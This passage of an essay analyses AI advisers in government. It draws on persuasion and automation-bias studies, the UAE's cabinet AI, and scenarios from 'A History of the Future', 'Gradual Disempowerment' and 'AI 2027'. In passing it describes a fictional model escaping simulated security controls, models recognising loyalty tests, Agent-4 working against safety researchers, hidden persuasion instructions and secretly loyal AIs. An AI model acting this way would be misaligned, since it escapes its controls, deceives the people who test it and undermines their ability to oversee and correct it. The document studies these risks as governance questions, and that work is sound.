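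These replies are a better explanation of why leaders would want good advice than of why they would want the public to have it. A president with a superb private adviser could use it to run a pandemic response well or to conceal a bad one. The 5% would also have to be able to change their minds, but Shulman himself says that the heaviest consumers of political news often read it because they enjoy having their views confirmed.

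### When advice becomes rule

Suppose that an official gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, an adviser gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 decisions they will disagree about 23 times. The official will be right in 4 of those cases and the adviser in 19, so the chance that the official is right to overrule the adviser is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19) ≈ 0.17, or about 17%.

If the adviser improves to 99%, the official's chance of being right when they disagree drops to about 4%. He could still improve the decisions by overruling the adviser only when he is right, but unless he can recognise those cases, he does best by always agreeing. He keeps the formal authority to decide, but the adviser's judgement determines nearly every outcome.

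This can happen even to a diligent official if he expects to have to explain his decisions. Radiologists already work under a version of this pressure. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study with more than 1,300 participants, who tended to see a radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. The same team had found that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable when the radiologist agreed with the AI, according to Penn State. Telling the jurors how often the AI made mistakes also lowered the perceived liability. A published track record could protect a dissenting minister in the same way, because the public would know from a figure of 95% that the adviser is wrong one time in twenty.

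*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* gives limited support to Shulman's claim that politicians could deflect blame onto an AI. Participants in that 2025 experiment judged people who had followed advice to behave selfishly, and an AI adviser was about as good as a human one at deflecting blame. Participants put slightly more responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI, with average scores of 37.8 and 35.7, and they punished the decision-maker no less for following a human.

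The official's remaining power is to set the goal. A president who cares more about schools than about infection rates can tell the adviser so, and no record of accurate forecasts can prove him wrong. But the adviser Shulman describes also identifies which people to dismiss and which rules to abolish, and a leader who approves a long list of these steps may not notice that one sacrifices something he values. Whoever trained the adviser has influence over those choices, even if the president gives all the orders.

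Officials are free to stop consulting the AI, but this would be hard in practice. They would go back to getting one decision in five wrong, and voters could see the mistakes because they have the same adviser on their phones.

### How far people defer

Shulman's case depends on people learning which advisers deserve their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In the first, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer either always, half the time or never, depending on the group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the chatbot always argued against their answer.

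The chatbot persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong four times in a row. Its track record mattered, though less than one might hope. A good record also made deception easier. When the chatbot with the perfect record argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of students, although there were only 24 in that group.

In the paper's main comparison, people followed a reliable assistant more often than an unreliable one only if they learned the correct answers. Those who learned them followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%, while those who didn't followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83% versus 65%). Jones and colleagues point out that political questions may never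 get a decisive answer. A minister who asks whether a tax reform will raise growth might wait five years to find out, and even then economists could disagree about the cause. Shulman's scored forecasts would help only on questions that someone can score.

An AI adviser can also make people less likely to admit ignorance, even when "we don't know yet" may be the correct answer, as it may be for a health minister in the first week of an outbreak. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about tiny visual details in films, which their AI nearly always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later one, access to the AI cut correct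 answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less and their accuracy with it rose to 17%, but they still declined only 2% of the time.

Answering film trivia for small payments is very different from making decisions in a cabinet meeting, and training may reduce automation bias, the habit of relying too much on automated advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, though the researchers couldn't prove that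 training was the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Good advice makes the problem worse, however. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An adviser as good as Shulman hopes for would give officials very little practice at catching its mistakes.

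### How far advice shifts political views

An adviser could also change what officials and voters want. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political statements with AI models. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted their views 41% more than a written message from the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion.

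In these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Another group used an unmodified version and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

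The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation by 21 points. The main obstacle for the hidden campaign was that the chatbot had too few chances to bring up the policy. Even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the group with the modified chatbot never saw the policy mentioned.

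This is reassuring about ordinary users, who mostly ask chatbots about other things, but much less so about ministers, who would consult a government adviser about policy all day and so give it many chances to persuade them. An honest adviser would have no instruction to change their minds, but the 21-point shift gives some idea of how useful a hidden instruction could be to whoever inserted it.

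### An AI adviser in a real cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a more formal role in government than most countries have. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. The Dubai Media Office said the system would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, wrote that the plan followed a successful trial in cabinet meetings, and that a related system could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%.

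The government appears to have done this. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system in the present tense as an advisory member of all these boards, and Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that it joined federal boards in January 2026. In April the prime minister renamed the Ministerial Development Council the AI and Development Council. According to the Dubai Media Office, the council reviews policies and legislation for the cabinet and supervises the spread of AI through federal operations. The government also wants AI agents at work in half of its sectors and operations within two years.

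On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Adviser System with 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and laws, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). It isn't clear whether this is a new form of the system promised for January or an addition to it. Two weeks later Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which governs the largest emirate, held its first meeting using its own AI platform. According to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), the tools shaped the discussion of public programmes. On 25 November the federal cabinet approved another platform, FedAI, whose stated aim was the "fastest, most efficient government", according to The National.

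Ministers still hold formal authority because they decide whether to take the system's advice. Whether they still hold actual authority depends on how often they reject that advice and what consequences they face when they do, but the announcements focus on speed and efficiency instead. The September system also does more than advise. According to Al Amir, it works with ministers around the clock to follow up on their decisions and how officials carry them out, which is much of a chief of staff's job.

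The Emirati case is a weak test of Shulman's hopes, which depend on rivalry, because the country has no political parties to train competing models or audit the government's. His account of how leaders would behave fits the case better. Emirati leaders have adopted AI advice because they want results, and they didn't need to persuade the public first.

### Lock-in and coups

Shulman expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better. Few people would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, but many might ask an AI to help them keep their faith or political principles. The AI could then steer them away from anything that might change their minds.

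He worries more about governments that do this to their own officials. A ruling party could use an AI to maximise its members' scores on a measure of loyalty. The highest scorers would be those who really believed the party line, and the next generation of leaders would come from them. Shulman contrasts this with Mikhail Gorbachev, who reached the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible. When Wiblin asked what anyone could do about it, Shulman joked that he had nothing, then suggested studying the effect, so that dictators at least don't delude themselves by accident, and refusing to sell them models that produce such propaganda.

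Shulman worries that AI could make coups easier by replacing the people they have always needed. A president who wants to overthrow the constitution must find soldiers and police willing to help, and many would refuse. Machines that do this work and obey whoever commands them would remove that protection. Shulman wants military AIs to reject illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, under rules that a large supermajority has approved and rival parties can audit. He also suggests holding elections more often if technological progress speeds up tenfold or more, since a single term could otherwise cover decades' worth of change. Wiblin pointed out that this would probably take a constitutional amendment in the United States.

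## "A History of the Future" (2025): people hold the offices and AIs decide

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (February 2025) describes leaders who get excellent AI advisers and lose control anyway. The AIs never rebel, and Americans are still electing presidents in the 2030s. But by 2040 people only hold the offices and own the assets, while AIs make effectively all the decisions. Carl Shulman, by contrast, expects good AI advisers to help leaders get what they want.

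Obedient AI arrives early in the story. In 2027 researchers at Anthropic experiment on a model so determined to write a sad novel that it breaks out of simulated security controls to stop other software from making the book happier. By altering its internal workings, they make it equally determined to write a happy novel. By then developers can also make a model corrigible, meaning that it accepts later changes to its goals.

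"A History of the Future" assumes that the technology for controlling AI goals arrived in time. One of the readers who asked L Rudolf L to justify this explained how developers might fool themselves. They could tell a model that it is now free, then watch whether it returned to its old goals. But a capable model might recognise the test, so passing it would be weak evidence of how the model would behave with real freedom. Someone who rejects the assumption should expect an earlier and different disaster, but accepting it lets readers focus on whether people can lose control of AIs that do as they are told.

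### Humans in the loop

By 2028 in L Rudolf L's timeline, one wing of the Democratic Party wants a law requiring a human "in the loop" in many company and government functions. Critics object that people will rubber-stamp what the AI produces and collect a salary. Some supporters agree, and see the jobs as a way to pay people an income until the country can afford to do it directly. The Republicans oppose the idea and win the presidency, but the European Union passes a milder version that year.

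By about 2030, an office worker in a rich country spends a few hours attending a team meeting, checking on the AIs and approving whatever decisions the law or a contract requires a person to approve. Now and then someone changes a goal by typing a paragraph. Companies complain to governments about the rules, and everyone admits off the record that humans aren't really in the loop. Governments often require AIs to monitor compliance, so one AI makes a decision, a person approves it, and a second AI confirms that the person approved it.

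Even a conscientious official can end up approving decisions she hasn't properly reviewed. If AIs prepare 2,000 decisions a day and she has three hours, she can give each one about five seconds. She could insist on more time, but companies that wait for her lose business to competitors that don't. In the story, many AI-run companies move to less regulated places between 2030 and 2033 and serve their customers from there. People still make the strategic choices themselves, because the AIs are only about as good as humans at long projects with no clear measure of success. As the AIs improve, people hand over more of those choices.

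By 2036 nearly everyone in the European Union lives on some regular payment from the state. Interest groups have each fought for their own privileges and against a universal basic income. The result is a patronage network that people without AI help "literally could not understand". People earn their payments by taking part in elaborate rites and bureaucracies. Parliaments could still vote to reform the system, but members would have to ask an AI which constituents a reform would ruin, and would then need AIs to carry it out. AIs gained this role because ordinary lobbying made the system too complicated for people to follow, not because anyone seized power.

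The United States prefers small businesses to invented office jobs. Under a 2033 law, robot makers can't sell everyday services directly to consumers. Local people apply for licences and government loans instead. A man in Prescott, Arizona, might own ten plumbing robots while an AI handles his planning and accounts, so he does almost nothing himself but isn't on welfare. A few families in each district soon control the licences, and marrying into one becomes a common ambition. Politics still determines who gets an income, but it has little influence on what the economy does.

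### Hundreds of robots for every person

By the mid-2030s, robots are building most of the new robots. L Rudolf L measures their labour by the number of human workers it would replace:

| Year | Robot labour, in human workers |
|---|---|
| 2035 | about 1 billion |
| 2036 | about 3 billion |
| 2037 | 15 billion |
| 2038 | 90 billion |
| 2039 | 600 billion |
| 2040 | 4.5 trillion |

This is a 4,500-fold rise in five years, or an average of 4,500^(1/5) ≈ 5.4-fold a year, so robot labour doubles about every five months. The 2040 total is roughly 550 robot workers for each person alive today. L Rudolf L warns that the comparison means less each year, because the robots increasingly do work that no human ever did.

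American and Chinese leaders drive the expansion because each side fears losing to the other. In 2034 the Chinese Communist Party tells citizens to "eat bitterness", which means accepting living standards stuck at about $37,000 a head while the state puts its resources into robots. By 2037 the two countries are grabbing land on Mars, and each launches high-speed weapons at the other's unmanned factories there. While the weapons are still accelerating, AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system between the two countries, and the weapons cut their engines early and miss. The deal may well prevent a war, and a legislature would hardly have had time to debate it. L Rudolf L doesn't mention any human approving it.

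One reader thought AI progress in the story mysteriously slowed down around 2030 and expected much stranger events after that. L Rudolf L replied that it doesn't slow down. AIs do AI research at unprecedented speed, but they still have to run expensive experiments, and extra intelligence makes little visible difference because a lack of intelligence is holding back very little. The reader still thought a robot economy that could double in about a week, as grass can, was only a year or two away. That pace would leave no time for the licences, the oversight laws or the European payments. Institutions in the story have about a decade to adapt and still fail, so readers who expect faster change have even less reason to rely on them.

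### Why rulers stop needing their people

A government that lives on income tax has a selfish reason to run good schools. If a year of schooling costs $10,000 and later brings in $15,000 of extra tax, the government gains $5,000. Once employers use robots instead of hiring the graduates, that extra tax disappears. The government can tax the robots' owners however little schooling people get, and it saves $10,000 for each year of schooling it cuts.

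*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out the general argument a month before L Rudolf L's story appeared. States serve their people partly because voters can punish them, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. This need protects people even where elections are weak. AI that replaces human work can weaken both kinds of control without anyone intending it. Politicians may still pass laws while AIs advise them on what to pass, draft the text and interpret it afterwards.

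Shulman worried that obedient machines would make coups easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that dictators already in power could use robot police and soldiers to put down any uprising. A survey, *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), reports an economic model in which automation and repression each make the other more attractive. The model fits L Rudolf L's sequence, in which rulers who have automated their economies and armies no longer fear an uprising, and some become far crueller.

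L Rudolf L calls the problem the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to neglect their people. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, makes the same comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Gulf rulers spend a good deal of their oil money on their citizens, partly to keep them content. That weakens the claim that a state will look after its people only if it taxes them. But discontented citizens can still threaten a Gulf ruler, whereas in L Rudolf L's story drones and constant surveillance have removed that threat.

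By 2040 in "A History of the Future", the world's manufacturing output is over 1,000 times its 2025 level, yet governments would be hard-pressed to spend more than 1% of their resources on people. People needn't be poor as a result, because if government resources had also grown 1,000-fold, 1% of them would be ten times everything governments had in 2025. L Rudolf L expects even a small share of this wealth to make everyone comfortable within a few years. He compares spending on humans to today's foreign aid budgets, which have moral support but face constant pressure for cuts because no powerful group needs them. People might live well in such a world, but they would have no power to make governments keep supporting them.

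Voters still have some influence in 2036. When atrocities in Venezuela cause public outrage in the United States, the president removes the regime, and several others soon follow. The public gets what it wants because the technological gap makes removing these regimes almost effortless. Slowing the robot race with China would be much harder for the president, and nobody in the story successfully demands it.

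### China's promise to a billion people

The worst case in the story is North Korea, whose rulers let much of the population starve and forcibly sterilise nearly everyone else. Afterwards, the human members of the Chinese Communist Party meet to decide how they will rule. After a power struggle, the party commits to permanently maintaining a population of at least one billion Han Chinese. They will live in families, be free to have children and live at least as well as someone spending $40,000 a year in a rich country in 2025. The party will keep strict control of ideology, culture and strategy forever.

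This is the only explicit settlement in the story between rulers and the people they no longer need. It is materially generous, but China has about 1.4 billion people today, so it would allow the population to fall by about 400 million. It also mentions only the Han majority. By 2040 Xinjiang, home to most of China's Uyghurs, is among the regions where AIs run vast amounts of machinery without human involvement, and L Rudolf L doesn't say what happened to the people there. Since the party made the promise to itself, nobody outside the party can enforce it.

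One reader liked the idea and suggested adding a similar guarantee to the American constitution, since it is easier to ask for one now than it will be later. The reader admitted that future leaders might ignore it, but said aligned AIs might enforce a constitution better than the average president does. That would work only if developers had trained the AIs to put the constitution above the president's orders.

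L Rudolf L thinks that their self-image would restrain rulers in this position. American leaders see themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders care about the continuity of their civilisation. He cites Christopher Brown's book *Moral Capital*, which by his account traces early British opposition to slavery less to concern for slaves than to the idea that slavery insulted a uniquely free people.

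David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts less faith in ideals. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he described liberal democracy as a historical aberration that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, the ideals depended on that need and may fade with it. Brown's example suggests that ideals can sometimes constrain a government by themselves, but the rulers in that example still needed workers and sailors. In L Rudolf L's story, the American elite's sense of duty towards ordinary people is already waning in the late 2030s.

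### Do the people at the top lose control too?

In 2040, politicians, billionaires and senior advisers nominally run America, and trillionaires each command tens of millions of robots. They no longer understand what is happening, but their wealth and power are rising, so they see no reason to intervene. People who don't want to compete lose influence to those who do. L Rudolf L imagines a thousand people giving orders to a thousand AIs. Every AI obeys, but each order changes what the others can achieve, and after many rounds the world has moved towards whatever spreads fastest. Some human societies survive under AI bureaucracies that people probably couldn't dismantle.

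One reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AIs were fully helpful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, develops this objection in detail. The critic accepts that most citizens could lose power once states no longer need their labour, but argues that a few dozen people would still control the leading countries and AI companies. Truthful AIs could warn these people before they lost control, and because they would be so few, they could probably agree to limit competition. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

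A co-author of the paper replied that leaders already serve their institutions more than they direct them. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, though the monarchy has lost almost all its say over the revenue. A government's AIs might likewise be loyal to the state as an institution, leaving its human leaders to approve the AIs' decisions as a formality. If the AIs were loyal to a president personally, this would create a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

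The history of the British monarchy supports this only partly. Another commenter pointed out that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and Parliament's supporters later overthrew James II. Some later kings gave way peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. The comparison shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but it is weaker evidence that they wouldn't notice the loss, which is the claim the critic doubts.

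A defender of the paper illustrated its argument about competition with two teams of humans and AIs. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same order but adds that its humans must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives, so Team A wins, but its humans are no longer in power. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive.

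The answer depends on how much human control slows a team's growth. Suppose the teams start with the same number of robots and A's total grows by a factor of 5.4 each year, the average in L Rudolf L's figures. If human control slows B's growth to a factor of 5, B still has about 40% of all the robots after five years. If it slows B's growth to a factor of 3, B's share falls to 5%. With 40%, B could probably defend itself and bargain, but with 5% it would survive only if A allowed it to.

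A reader of L Rudolf L's story argued that spreading slightly faster than a rival usually brings only a small advantage, and that many different values are compatible with spreading fast. L Rudolf L called this a good point but expected more intelligence to make competition tighter, leaving less room to depart from the winning strategy. He saw plausible arguments for both competition with no slack and permanent lock-in in the long run. The reader replied that even fierce competition wouldn't wear away people's values, because preserving them would cost almost nothing in such a rich economy.

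*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AIs would be bad. Humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI could make decisions that serve them better than their own. We don't let ten-year-olds make big decisions, and adults might seem just as unready next to such an AI. In L Rudolf L's 2040, almost all Americans are reasonably well-off and doctors can cure every disease, which partly supports this view. But the argument requires AIs that act for the people affected, as parents do for a child, and the AIs in the story obey owners and officials who have less and less interest in everybody else. The notes suggest giving every citizen an AI to represent their political interests, which would help if governments still listened to it once they no longer needed citizens.

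Another reader objected that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with their armies of robots, would in effect have replaced the US government. L Rudolf L expected politicians to be good at recognising a serious threat to their power, and noted that the country has one government but several competing AI companies. The reader answered that the government would react too slowly, and that companies with superhuman powers of persuasion could convince the public that they were the more legitimate rulers. The US government's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models within hours. This supports L Rudolf L so far, but hardly tests the reader's scenario, because no AI company had a robot army at the time.

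### Evidence from 2026

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes changes across whole societies, which researchers can't easily test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of these changes in individual conversations with AI assistants. It found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the users' values, and some users appeared to follow the scripts word for word. Other users treated the AI as an authority figure. In data from user feedback, conversations that could disempower people became more common over time, though the researchers couldn't say why. A person who sends their partner a message written by an AI is doing roughly what L Rudolf L's officials do, but can stop at any time.

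*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a decision as delegated when someone adopts an AI's recommendation on an important matter with little checking, comparison or thought. Existing studies don't yet establish that this is widespread, because most measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, which might let researchers track it over time and catch it early.

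*The enrichment paradox* (2026) mathematically models one part of the process, the loss of human skill. It starts from three assumptions: people need some existing ability to learn more, they need practice, and they forget what they don't use. These lead to two stable outcomes, in which people either keep their skills or depend on the machine. The shift to dependence happens suddenly, when AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale. Recovery is then extremely slow, because people with almost no skill left have little to build on.

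The threshold follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of a real workforce. The paper does cite a real case of forgetting, in which doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks found 21% fewer precancerous growths when they had to work without it. That loss is serious but well short of a collapse. By 2040, though, the civil servants in L Rudolf L's story have been approving AI decisions for a decade, and they would find it much harder than those doctors to resume their old work.

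*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, people move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight back. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could provoke a major conflict before the technology arrives. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

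L Rudolf L includes more resistance than Jedlička finds in the academic accounts. Office workers obstruct attempts to replace them, online mobs attack companies that fire people, and a few violent cults carry out assassinations. In the mid-2030s India, Bangladesh and Brazil, which have about 1.8 billion people today, shut off almost all foreign trade and ban every robot and neural network. They escape the AI bureaucracies but could hardly resist an attack by a country that has robots. In the United States and the European Union, protest mostly leads to jobs, licences and payments, which make people's livelihoods depend on the system they were protesting against.

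*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, puts more trust in politics. It expects humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and sees these powers as the remedy for most kinds of disempowerment. Humans in L Rudolf L's story also keep much of this formal power. The two works differ on whether a law passed in 2040 would still change anything when AIs have to draft, interpret and carry it out.

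*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough. In L Rudolf L's story, most people have lost their influence by 2040. He is less definite about whether they could recover it. He writes that humans "likely" couldn't dismantle the AI bureaucracies, and nobody in the story has tried.

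## "AI 2027" (2025): how a committee comes to command the AI

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, ten to twenty people take command of the world's most powerful AI within about two months. They gain this power through a leak, a change to a contract, a vote, and a deal between the President and the heads of rival companies. The shift is easier to trace than the one in L Rudolf L's story, where leaders lose control so gradually that nobody could name the day it happened.

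Three people worked on the scenario full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 in what Astral Codex Ten calls a dramatic split. Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard, wrote the first draft early that year, and Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later. Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained why the scenario has two endings. The team worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, and they wanted to see what success would take. They tried for a while to write a version in which people had much longer than two or three months to fix the AI, but they couldn't make the politics believable, so the hopeful ending works only if a short delay is enough.

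The team neither considers the slowdown ending the most likely course nor recommends it, though it prefers the decision to slow down over the decision to race. The heading of one appendix calls the scenario a forecast, but its text describes the slowdown ending as a best guess at how people could "successfully muddle through", helped by luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

### From a leaked memo to a merger

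The government is involved in the project well before the crisis. OpenBrain, the fictional company in the lead, signs a contract with the Defense Department in 2026. The closed-off group that knows about the company's best models includes 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials. In May 2027 the contract starts to require security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires people who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might talk to the press.

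In September, the remaining safety researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they write a memo about it. In October, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials and executives, European leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

The White House is worried about Agent-4, jobs and the power of a private company. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee that includes several government officials and the company's leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. Then it tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and now has proper oversight. A contract amendment requires only the two parties' agreement, so Congress has no vote on the committee,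 and the public learns of it after the decision has been made.

The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training. Swayed by public pressure and their own fears, the members vote 6–4 to slow down. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 against slowing down. If the same ten people sit on it in both endings, two members' votes determine whether humans keep control or go extinct.

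Over the next three months, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and replaces it with a new line of models. The second model, Safer-2, is aligned.

Slowing down narrows OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, so the President seeks computing power from other American companies to protect that lead. In August his staff had drawn up a plan to take their data centres under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put defence needs ahead of ordinary business. In November he negotiates with the companies' leaders instead. They want to keep some power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does, so they accept a "soft nationalization" in return for places in the project. The President then uses the Act to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

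OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. American companies own about 70% in total, but the rest is scattered across small sites, needed for critical uses or too hard to secure. Until November, a senator or general who disliked OpenBrain's behaviour could have turned to a competitor, but after that the competitors' chief executives sit on the committee.

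### Rules for people who don't trust each other

Some of the people in the merged project fantasise about taking over the world, though none of them would put it that way. An executive can tell himself that the company must act first because the President will soon make the AIs loyal to himself, while the President can reason that nobody voted for the executive. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a real precedent from court documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, an old email in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned both men against a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to".

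Nobody in the story dares to move first, and the committee writes rules that make moving first harder. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec. The Spec also ranks commands, placing those the committee has formally approved above those from an individual project leader, and a leader's commands above those from everyone else in the project.

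The sign-off rule stops a chief executive or a president from quietly naming himself as the person the AI obeys. Its other effects depend on what "full" means, and the text doesn't make clear whether it is every member or a vote of the whole committee. If every member must agree, any one of them can also veto a change that would give Congress a share of the command. Suppose there are 15 members, each with an independent 95% chance of approving such a change. The chance that all of them approve is 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46, so even a very popular reform would fail more often than not. If a majority is enough, eight of the 15 could rewrite the Spec in their own favour.

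Those eight might not need to rewrite anything. The committee's formal orders are already at the top of the chain of command, and if they pass by majority, as the decision to slow down did, a faction with eight votes can give orders. The Spec of an early OpenBrain model includes a vague instruction not to break the law. Much depends on whether that instruction survives and whether it outranks the committee, but the story leaves both questions open.

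The size of each group matters too. Most of the officials presumably work for the President, who could dismiss them. Ten officials and five executives would therefore give him a fairly dependable majority, while the reverse would give the companies one. Congress, the courts, the opposition party and foreign governments have no seats.

Another rule forbids the AIs to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Without it, a chief executive with a legitimate right to command the current model could quite easily have it make the next one secretly loyal to him. According to the scenario's appendix on power grabs, this probably wouldn't even be illegal, and few people might be following what happened on the server. Since AIs do almost all the research by this point, the plot would fail if they refused to help. The rule doesn't prevent changes that the committee approves, however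 bad they are for everybody else. A current model that somebody had already corrupted with hidden loyalties could also ignore the rule.

Members, their staff and their AI assistants can also read the logs of all interactions with the models, so nobody can privately ask a superhuman AI how to get rid of a colleague. Members can still plot against each other without the AI's help. By February 2028 the project runs 400,000 copies of its best model, each thinking 75 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to 30 million people thinking at once. No human staff could check more than a small fraction of that work, so the members depend on AI assistants to tell them what is in the logs.

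The logs protect members from each other much better than they protect outsiders from the committee. If all the members agreed to deceive the public, only their own staff could find out. Some of the staff might leak, as someone at OpenBrain did in October. Consumer data is also exempt. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this does no harm because consumers don't yet have the most powerful models, but OpenBrain releases a superhuman one in May 2028. Unless the committee changes the rule, a member could then get that model's advice privately through an ordinary account.

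The committee faces its first big test in March 2028, when the Vice President is running in the presidential primaries. Members support different candidates, and because of the logs none of them can secretly ask the current model, Safer-3, for campaign advice. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want, since good answers would benefit the public as well as the government. Others reply that the same argument applies to every candidate. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody would probably blow the whistle on anything less.

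Equal access stops one party from having the best strategic advice to itself, but the agreement gives independents and small parties nothing. It also helps a government more than a challenger, because a president can act on good advice the next day, while his opponent can only promise to. The parties have access only because the committee allows it, and no law prevents the committee from withdrawing it.

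The rules barely cover the President's role as commander-in-chief. In February he asks Safer-3 how to deal with China, and it sets out three options: hold back and lose the race, pursue overwhelming superiority, or make a deal. He consults his advisers and the committee, then chooses superiority, with no mention of a vote. A president who commands the armed forces could claim the right to command their AIs too, a possibility raised in the appendix on power grabs. The Spec ranks the committee above any individual project leader, but the story never shows what the AI would do if the commander-in-chief gave it an order the committee had refused to approve.

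Members discuss larger questions with Safer-3, such as whether the Spec could give equal weight to everyone's interests and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, but they mostly try to avoid answering them.

### Would the law allow it?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. Schadlow's *Rebooting Defense Production Act* describes its basic power as skipping the line. The President can make companies fill contracts that promote the national defence before their other orders, so an arms manufacturer that needs copper can have its order filled first. The President can also allocate materials for the same purpose. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI under existing law.

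Part of the merger fits this power fairly well. OpenBrain's contract in the story carries a DX rating, the highest priority under the Act, and real contractors pass such ratings on to their suppliers. OpenBrain might therefore demand that cloud companies give it computing time before their other customers. Enough of these orders could leave rival laboratories with very few chips, even if nobody told them to stop their research.

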